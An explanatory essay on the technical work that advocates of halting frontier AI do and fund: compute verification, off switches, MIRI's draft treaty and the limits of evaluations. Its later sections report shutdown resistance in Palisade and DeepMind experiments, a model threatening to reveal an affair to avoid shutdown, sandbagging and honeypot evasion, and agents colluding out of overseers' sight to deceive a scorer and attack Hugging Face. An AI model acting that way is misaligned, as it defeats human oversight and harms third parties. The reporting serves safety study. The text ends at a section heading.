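# The technical research that advocates of halting frontier AI still do and fund

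## What a halt would stop, and who asks for one

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Some people who study it want governments to halt its development. They expect companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it, and they expect a catastrophe to follow. Several of them spent years looking for a way to control it. They now put the halt first but still do and fund technical work. They design ways to check what a data centre is computing, test models for dangerous behaviour, and plan the research that a halt would leave time for. They disagree with one another, and with their critics, about which of this work matters and whether it should come before other research on AI safety.

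### How developers build a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, developers start with random weights, have the model predict the next piece of text throughout an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. In post-training, the developer trains the model further, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Inference is the computation that produces an answer when a customer later asks the finished model a question, and it doesn't change the weights.

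Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations its chips perform. By outside estimates, the largest runs have passed 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one H100 would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to finish such a run. A hundred thousand of them at full speed would need less than twelve days, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a month is more realistic.

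A company that wants to train at the frontier has to gather tens of thousands of advanced chips and find the electricity to run them. Few firms can supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Advocates of a halt build on this scarcity, because inspectors can count chips and find a building that draws as much power as a town, but they cannot see an idea for a better algorithm. This approach works less well for post-training, which can make a model considerably more capable with much less computation than the original training run.

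### The alignment problem

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and on knowing whether they do. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour rather than setting its goals directly, and any internal aim that leads to the rewarded behaviour scores equally well. A model that has learned to please its graders may have learned to be helpful, to look helpful while being graded, or to do something else that coincided with helpfulness on the training tasks. The difference appears only when circumstances change. Reading the model's aims from its weights would settle the question, but researchers cannot do that yet. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, admits that his company still understands only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside its models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador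 que renunció* (2026).

With present systems, developers can usually notice a fault and train again. A system that understood its situation better than its developers did could behave well under test and resist correction afterwards, so the first serious failure might be impossible to undo. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has worked on this problem for over twenty years. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 50%, against about 10% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. These figures are personal judgements without experimental evidence, but the worry does not depend on Soares's higher estimate. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic whose own figure is above 10%,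 wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as reprinted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

### Halt, pause and slowdown

A halt is an enforced international stop to training more capable general AI. People could keep using existing models. A pause is a stop that ends on a set date or when a condition is met, and companies could in principle agree on one among themselves. A slowdown lets training continue at a limited pace.

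MIRI (2024) said that its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent disaster. The halt would apply to general systems, and Soares wants researchers to turn to narrower ones, such as AI for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would leave today's applications in use.

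PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, presses lawmakers to ban superintelligence. Both groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, as did the Congress of Christian Leaders and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation.

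The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology and gives research grants. In March 2023 it asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support (Particle.news, *Hundreds Sign Cross-Spectrum Call to Prohibit Superintelligent AI Development*). More than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

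How much a prohibition on superintelligence differs from a halt depends on how close superintelligence is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read the institute's statement as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. He pointed out that the statement's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own forecasts it would barely affect AI development in that time. But if the next generation or two of models could build their own successors, a prohibition would forbid nearly the same training runs as a halt.

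The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wants a slowdown. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors of its July 2026 plan, explained in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of the single year the group now expects. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author who used to work at OpenAI, said the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems.

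### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI is the clearest case of an organisation that turned from alignment research to asking for a halt, because it spent most of its history on alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was wrong, and the institute took up alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematics of idealised reasoners. One of its alignment papers defines corrigibility, meaning that an AI system cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, and examines how to write an agent's preferences so that it neither prevents its makers from pressing a shutdown button nor causes them to press it. Another gives a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements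 before anyone has proved them. In 2017 MIRI added a second, more engineering-heavy programme.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that that programme had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI says it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to communications and governance in 2023. In November 2023 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, still introduced MIRI to a United States Senate forum as an institute that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe (Bourgon 2023, *Written statement*).

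In January 2024 MIRI announced new priorities, with policy first, communications second and research third. Its policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the subject far better. If governments were unwilling to go that far, MIRI wanted them at least to build an off switch, meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous development later.

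MIRI ranked policy above research because it thought its policy work, though very unlikely to succeed, was more likely to succeed than any alternative. Its hope in a technical solution had fallen, while the public had reacted better than its staff expected to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's warnings in the press. Time was the deciding factor, since MIRI's staff thought advanced AI could arrive soon. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence in nine years, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says its staff would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. The case for putting policy first thus rests on two forecasts, that alignment research moves slowly and that superintelligence will come soon, and someone who doubts either has little reason to accept it. By the same reasoning, alignment research would regain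 its value if governments gave it enough time, and MIRI said it had grown more pessimistic about such work in the case where policy failed to provide that time.

One MIRI staff member dissented in the announcement itself, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage and that it should move towards technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards and metrics that regulators could rely on. MIRI later did part of this by setting up a Technical Governance Team. Technical governance is technical work meant to make it possible to write, check and enforce rules on AI.

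It is harder to tell how much alignment research MIRI still does, because it doesn't give the share of its budget that goes to this work. When a forum user, Roko, asked in 2024 what the institute was doing, a member of its communications team mentioned "some alignment research (though much less than before)". That June the team working on the mathematics of idealised reasoners left to continue independently. MIRI's current statement of its work, *Research*, describes alignment as "a fairly small part" of what it does and gives its focus as attempting to halt the development of increasingly general AI models through discussions with policymakers. MIRI's total spending stayed fairly constant as it moved money from alignment to other work. Yearly expenses ran between $5.4 million and $7.7 million from 2019 to 2023, and in late 2024 MIRI projected $6.5 to $7 million for 2025.

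### The setting at the end of 2026

For most of MIRI's history the companies building frontier AI gave no sign of wanting limits on its pace. But on 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the United States government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The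 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the programmer Simon Willison cites a later total of 1,324.

The employees asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted this among the letter's key moves, since people who did not yet think it was time to slow down could still sign. OpenAI similarly answered that AI may one day speed up the development of frontier models so much that the world will have to pace it. The signatories, many of whom build these systems, also admitted that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier on purpose. This is the most useful part of the letter for technical research on a halt, because a government would have to find out who is training what to enforce either a speed limit or a stop.

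Amodei went further than the letter in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. His plan has three steps:

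1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that somebody can verify what it promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Here Amodei suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares, as Infobae notes, to the SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles.

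He stated explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. He had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive or act coherently, he wrote, and studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

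Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great. He also believes that careful developers can build it safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He proposed legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. One possible rule would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks.

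Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that the argument about authoritarian states seems to count only against a pause that China does not join. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that bound all the relevant parties, and he found no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build such systems safely. MIRI does not share that belief. Both MIRI and Amodei want time for safety research and want outsiders to be able to check on developers. But Amodei expects a year or two of alignment work to achieve a lot, while MIRI sets no date and expects disaster if companies build superintelligence with anything like present knowledge.

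Some American legislators side with the stricter view. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as well as proposals with bipartisan support that range from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. These rules would have little effect unless someone could check whether developers were obeying them.

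### The five kinds of technical work

The technical work that advocates of a halt do or fund falls into five kinds:

- Checking limits on computing power, which means finding out where the AI chips are and what their owners use them for, without having to trust the owners.
- Building the means to stop training, so that a government could shut down a dangerous project on demand.
- Showing that AI systems are dangerous, through experiments on what models can do and on how they behave when they believe nobody is watching.
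- Deciding where the line should lie between permitted and forbidden development, and moving it as methods improve.
- Planning what alignment researchers would do during a halt, and with which models.

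## The case for building the means to stop before anyone decides to stop

MIRI's Technical Governance Team works mainly on checking compliance with limits on computing power and on building the means to stop training. Its members want a halt, but no major government does yet, so they mainly ask governments to keep a halt possible. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) urge governments to build the off switch that MIRI called for in 2024 and to make it capable of stopping dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They stress that building it would not commit anyone to using it.

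### Why the tools would have to come first

According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, states often gain the will for a policy suddenly, and a near miss or a surge of public support could give them the will to halt frontier AI development.

A government that stopped alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but let everyone else continue, they would probably gain a couple of years. A lasting stop therefore needs an agreement that includes rivals, and rivals will not trust each other to comply. The United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips, and inspectors can't check chips they have not found. The team concludes that governments should start finding the chips, writing the laws and testing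 inspection methods before an emergency.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that governments may lose the ability to stop AI development if they wait. Chips spread to more owners and countries. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. A company might also release a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues point out that once people can do great harm just by running a model, governments have to control inference as well as training, which is more invasive. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when the last chance to act will pass, so he recommends early steps that cost little. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the team's conference papers, these include tracking existing and new chips, developing verification technology and sharing information between the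 United States and China.

It is less clear how long the preparation takes. Barnett and Scher write that even if world leaders and AI companies decided tomorrow to build an off switch, the process would likely take months or more. They say researchers still have to work out which parts need a long head start. The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that operators could fit quickly to existing data centres, which could shorten the head start if it works. The claim that the tools take years to build is therefore a judgement. The team relies more on the argument that a government that prepares early wastes a modest sum if it never needs the switch, whereas one that prepares late may no longer be able to build one that works.

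Barnett and Scher also address people who do not expect AI to escape human control. Whatever a government believes about alignment, it can better keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists if it can find large clusters of chips and monitor their use. The same powers would help an authoritarian government. Barnett and Scher accept that risk and want to reduce it through a multilateral treaty that binds every member equally. Scher and colleagues reply that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, which they consider a far greater danger. That reply would do little to persuade people who think superintelligence is decades away. They would have to decide whether better protection against misuse justifies the extra surveillance.

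### The research agenda of May 2025

Barnett and Scher's agenda contains about 400 research questions, arranged by four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. In the scenario they favour, countries build the off switch and later use it to halt frontier development. In the second, which they call a US National Project, the American government races to develop advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with companies developing AI under little government control. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rated how much of each major risk every scenario carries:

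| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in of bad values or rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they follow mainly from how they describe each scenario. A halt gets low ratings partly because the description assumes that countries carry it out. They concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy, because it leaves open how development would resume. They reject the alternatives as reckless. Under Light-Touch, they expect foreign states to steal the companies' models. They doubt that threats of sabotage can keep the peace for long, since each side has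 to see the other's projects clearly and be able to sabotage them.

Many of the questions matter in more than one scenario. An American government racing China would also want to know how much computing power China has and how to keep models from spreading. Barnett and Scher think such a government might decide partway through that the race was too dangerous and seek a halt instead, and it could then use the same research.

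Some advocates of a halt divide it into three stages. The first responds to an emergency, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's computers, and governments can skip it if they act before one occurs. The second is a short pause of months to years, which the United States could begin alone if it had a large enough lead over China. During the pause, countries would build the institutions for the third stage, a moratorium that might last decades.

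Work on the switch is at an early stage. Barnett and Scher write that existing plans lack a concrete goal, so they give priority to a detailed design. They ask whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under which laws. They also ask what the smallest useful version would be, perhaps one that covers only the United States. Finally, they ask how to protect the switch from hackers, from officials without the authority to use it, and from an AI system that might turn it against other AI projects.

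The hardest part, in their view, is winning broad support among decision-makers, which engineering alone cannot do. Verification research may still help. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager, Scher and 24 others, argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether the parties can verify it.

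### The draft agreement of November 2025

The team then drafted a treaty that could put a halt into effect. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025 and again in July 2026, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI. Its fifteen articles cover four areas.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other powers later. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, test models and update the technical definitions. In an emergency, its director-general could change important thresholds for up to thirty days without the council's approval.

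Members would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation and would approve and monitor somewhat smaller ones. They would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspectors. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards and close any facility where inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing.

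Better algorithms could make up for missing chips, so members would also control or ban research that brings general AI closer to superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

Members would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If someone tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could carry out cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

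A member that suspected cheating could request an inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could apparently block one on its own territory. To partly make up for this, Scher and colleagues would have both countries run their own checks through their intelligence agencies and receive everything the technical body learns.

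Countries are not expected to adopt all this at once, and the paper sketches one path that talks might take, without recommending it. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and would begin to track chips and fund research on verification. Next, they would give each other yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and the full treaty would follow.

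The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift its restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in their field and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. They leave the details open to debate, so a government that signed could not know how long the halt would last. A country could leave after twelve months' notice but would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable.

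Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has weaknesses, and that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They believed the draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect at once, but warned that new methods could undermine it. Historically, they note, the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a limit that seemed safe in November 2025 would be about three times looser a year later. They also chose to let existing chips keep running, which preserves the benefits of current AI but would let a country that broke the treaty move quickly. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They also warn that a covert state project might survive all the inspections. World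 leaders would then have to choose between living with that risk and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

### Supporters who do not want a halt now

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends much of the same preparation without endorsing a halt. It published its proposals, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, in August 2026 in response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter in which AI company employees asked for the ability to slow automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they think the form of pacing they prefer would be impossible without preparation now. Under that form, governments would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and give any company that crossed one incentives to move people and chips into safety work or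 into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

IFP calls its measures low-regret because they should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. Six of its 23 recommendations concern verification. It wants government and industry to set up a consortium to provide hardware for testing, offer prizes and build a data centre whose workloads outsiders could check. In one proposed contest, teams would sign mock agreements on the use of their chips and could win prizes by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated.

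IFP wants verification mainly so that governments can restrict the most dangerous work and leave the rest alone, whereas MIRI wants it so that they can stop frontier development. IFP argues that governments that wanted a reliable international agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Without better technology, it warns, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing.

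IFP's reasoning also weakens part of MIRI's case. If inspections and closed data centres would be enough for a crude stop, a full halt needs less new technology than a selective limit does. The draft treaty likewise has inspectors begin with physical access to the chips, with special monitoring hardware coming later to allow more uses of them. Before a sudden halt, governments would probably most need a record of where the chips are, the legal power to act and trained inspectors. More advanced devices would mostly determine how much useful computing could continue during the halt.

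IFP and MIRI's team also disagree about competition with China. Seven of IFP's recommendations aim to extend the American lead, partly to give the United States more time to deal with risky research. Barnett and Scher agree that a lead could be useful before a halt, and also favour tight controls on chip exports. But they consider an American race to superintelligence unacceptably dangerous.

Verification also has supporters outside the movement for a halt. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose chief executive opposes a pause. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) wrote that IFP's recommendations would give countries more options as powerful systems develop. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a trusted verification system could be one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of frontier AI.

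### Who does the work, and what it costs

IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. MIRI's team is one of the groups involved, and MIRI says the team does not do alignment research. To bring in newcomers, it ran an eight-week fellowship in early 2026 that paid $1,200 a week, plus travel and housing for an opening week in Berkeley, according to Brewer and Barnett's *Announcing* (2025). MIRI's list of the fellows' projects includes a study of whether secure areas inside chips could support monitoring that protects the owner's privacy.

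Some early steps are cheap. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would record the data entering and leaving an AI cluster. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Testing such devices on the machines that AI companies use costs far more. IFP puts the price of a single advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack at over $3 million, almost half of what MIRI expected to spend in total in 2025. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP therefore wants AI companies and cloud providers to donate hardware and philanthropists to pay for prizes. It also wants two American research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to start verification programmes.

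IFP would give a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's main office for testing AI models. IFP asks Congress for at least $84 million a year for the centre and has recommended a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested $50 million to $100 million a year. Either budget would cover all of the centre's work, of which verification is only a part. According to IFP, no organisation is currently responsible for making sure verification tools would be ready if governments needed them soon.

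## The case for showing danger, and what tests can and cannot show

A government will use an off switch only if its leaders believe that AI has become dangerous. Some of the technical work that advocates of a halt support therefore tries to find out what AI systems can do and how they behave. Most of this work consists of evaluations, in which researchers give a model tasks or place it in an invented situation and record what happens. AI companies run evaluations too, often to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Advocates of a halt accept evaluations as evidence of danger but deny that they can show a model is safe, which can look like a double standard.

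### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give MIRI's reasons. A successful test sets a lower bound on capability. If a model breaks into a computer in a test, it can break into computers of that kind. A failed attempt sets no upper bound, because the same model may later do better with further training, better tools or different prompts. No finite set of tests covers every way of using a model, and researchers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best it can do.

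They illustrate this with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skills, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common programming error that lets an attacker overwrite a computer's memory. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better software tools. It exploited 71% of the errors on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times, so the original result had understated its ability by a factor of twenty.

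Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people. If testers can get more out of a model than any attacker could, and they still find no way to do harm with it, that is real evidence that the model is safe from misuse. Testers can have this advantage if nobody steals the weights and they work with versions that lack safety training or train the model specifically for dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not the intelligence service of a large state. They also consider it extremely likely that current tests miss important threats.

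They see no comparable way to test whether a model would act against its makers on its own. Such a model might use abilities that testers failed to draw out, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Testers would also have to know what the model would choose to do with its abilities. Some researchers try to find out with honeypots, which are situations where a model could do harm apparently unobserved. A honeypot can catch a model misbehaving, but good behaviour in one is weak evidence of alignment, because the model may have recognised the trap.

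Tests of one model are also a poor guide to the next. Early safety frameworks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind assumed that milder abilities would appear before dangerous ones and give developers time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart reply that a single improvement in method could produce both together. A badly misaligned model might also cause harm during training or internal use, before the final tests.

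They think evaluations can help policy by serving as coordination points. A published result gives officials and companies a shared fact to argue from when they debate a risk, and an alarming one can build support for restrictions that last until someone can justify a claim of safety. MIRI therefore lists the paper under technical governance, not alignment.

### How much a clean result is worth

A test's value depends on how often it raises an alarm for dangerous models and how often it does so for safe ones. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so each has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. If the test wrongly raises an alarm for 2% of the 900 safe models, it produces 18 false alarms.

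Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 80 of them along with 18 safe models. Of the 98 flagged models, 80 are dangerous, or 82%. Of the 902 that pass, 20 are dangerous, or 2%. Passing the test therefore lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%.

Now suppose the dangerous models have become good at recognising tests and behave well during them, so the test catches only 20%. It raises 20 correct alarms and the same 18 false ones, and 80 dangerous models pass.

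| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 2% |
| 20% | 53% | 8% |

With the weaker test, a clean result lowers the estimate only from 10% to 8%, so it provides almost no information. An alarm still raises the estimate fivefold, but it is less informative than an alarm from the stronger test, and would be even less so if safe models set off more false alarms. False alarms are a small worry in tests of pure capability, since a model can hardly break into a computer without having the skill. They matter much more in tests of what a model is inclined to do, because a harmless model may misbehave in an artificial situation for reasons that would not apply elsewhere.

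### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Critics raise this worry about experiments by Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Palisade tested whether models would let someone switch them off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls its study the most comprehensive on the question so far. Thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, each model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

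Palisade then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3 but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only after Palisade told it that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their behaviour, rebuilt the experiment for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team's write-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model ran the fatal command at once. This test was stricter than Palisade's, since a model that looked around before complying was counted as non-compliant.

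| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance word about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come; comply with it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction; keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |

The wording in the last two rows also brought o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini to full compliance, across 500 runs each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. The team concluded that the models had two conflicting instructions and no clear sign of which took priority. It considered this an accident risk but saw no strong evidence of a drive to survive. It did not claim that its wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well when the team tried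 them.

Thorstad, a philosopher, objects to what people infer from such results. He grants that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. But the argument for existential risk requires models to resist shutdown when their actions would lead to a catastrophe, and nothing important depended on Palisade's maths problems. Most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and he thinks the results for the other twelve might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. He makes a similar point about an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails, learnt that a supervisor with a secret affair planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal the affair. The experiment shows that the behaviour is possible in a constructed situation, but the argument for catastrophe needs much stronger evidence.

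A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the experiments matter even if models have no survival drive. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable system can work out that it should avoid shutdown, and the commenter thought the results suggest that models already reason this way. The commenter added that a sentence in the prompt can prevent one such behaviour, but nobody can list in advance every harmful step a system might find useful. A member of the team replied that an instruction to finish a task fully explains the results, which are no evidence that training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves.

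Both accounts fit the data, but they lead to different predictions. If ambiguous instructions were the whole problem, better instructions should keep solving it as models improve, whereas if the commenter is right, similar behaviour should keep reappearing in situations the instructions didn't cover. A staged experiment with an obvious conflict can't settle which is right. Behaviour that nobody planned is better evidence, and two events in July 2026 provided some.

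### The attack on Hugging Face

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent two staff members to OpenAI to study the first of these events, together with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a string of characters as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than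 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. Submitting them would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would search their records to see how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to deceive it by tampering with their records, replacing the targets with easier ones or interfering with the scoring. They turned to Hugging Face mainly hoping to find earlier ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scoring worked. One agent found valid passwords exposed on the internet, and by the afternoon of 11 July agents were running their own code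 on the company's servers. METR followed 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

This is much harder to dismiss as an artefact than Palisade's maths problems, because nobody had designed the situation to provoke an attack and Hugging Face is a real company. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release and, according to METR, had not built to demonstrate bad behaviour. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but with its filters against hacking switched off.

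METR established what the agents did more firmly than why they did it. The seven questions METR and OpenAI agreed on for the inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things elsewhere. The investigators had six days on site and could not run the research model themselves. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they took instructions from one another so readily, but METR could not follow this up. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that those agents had misled them.

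According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A thorough inquiry might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

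### The British test runs

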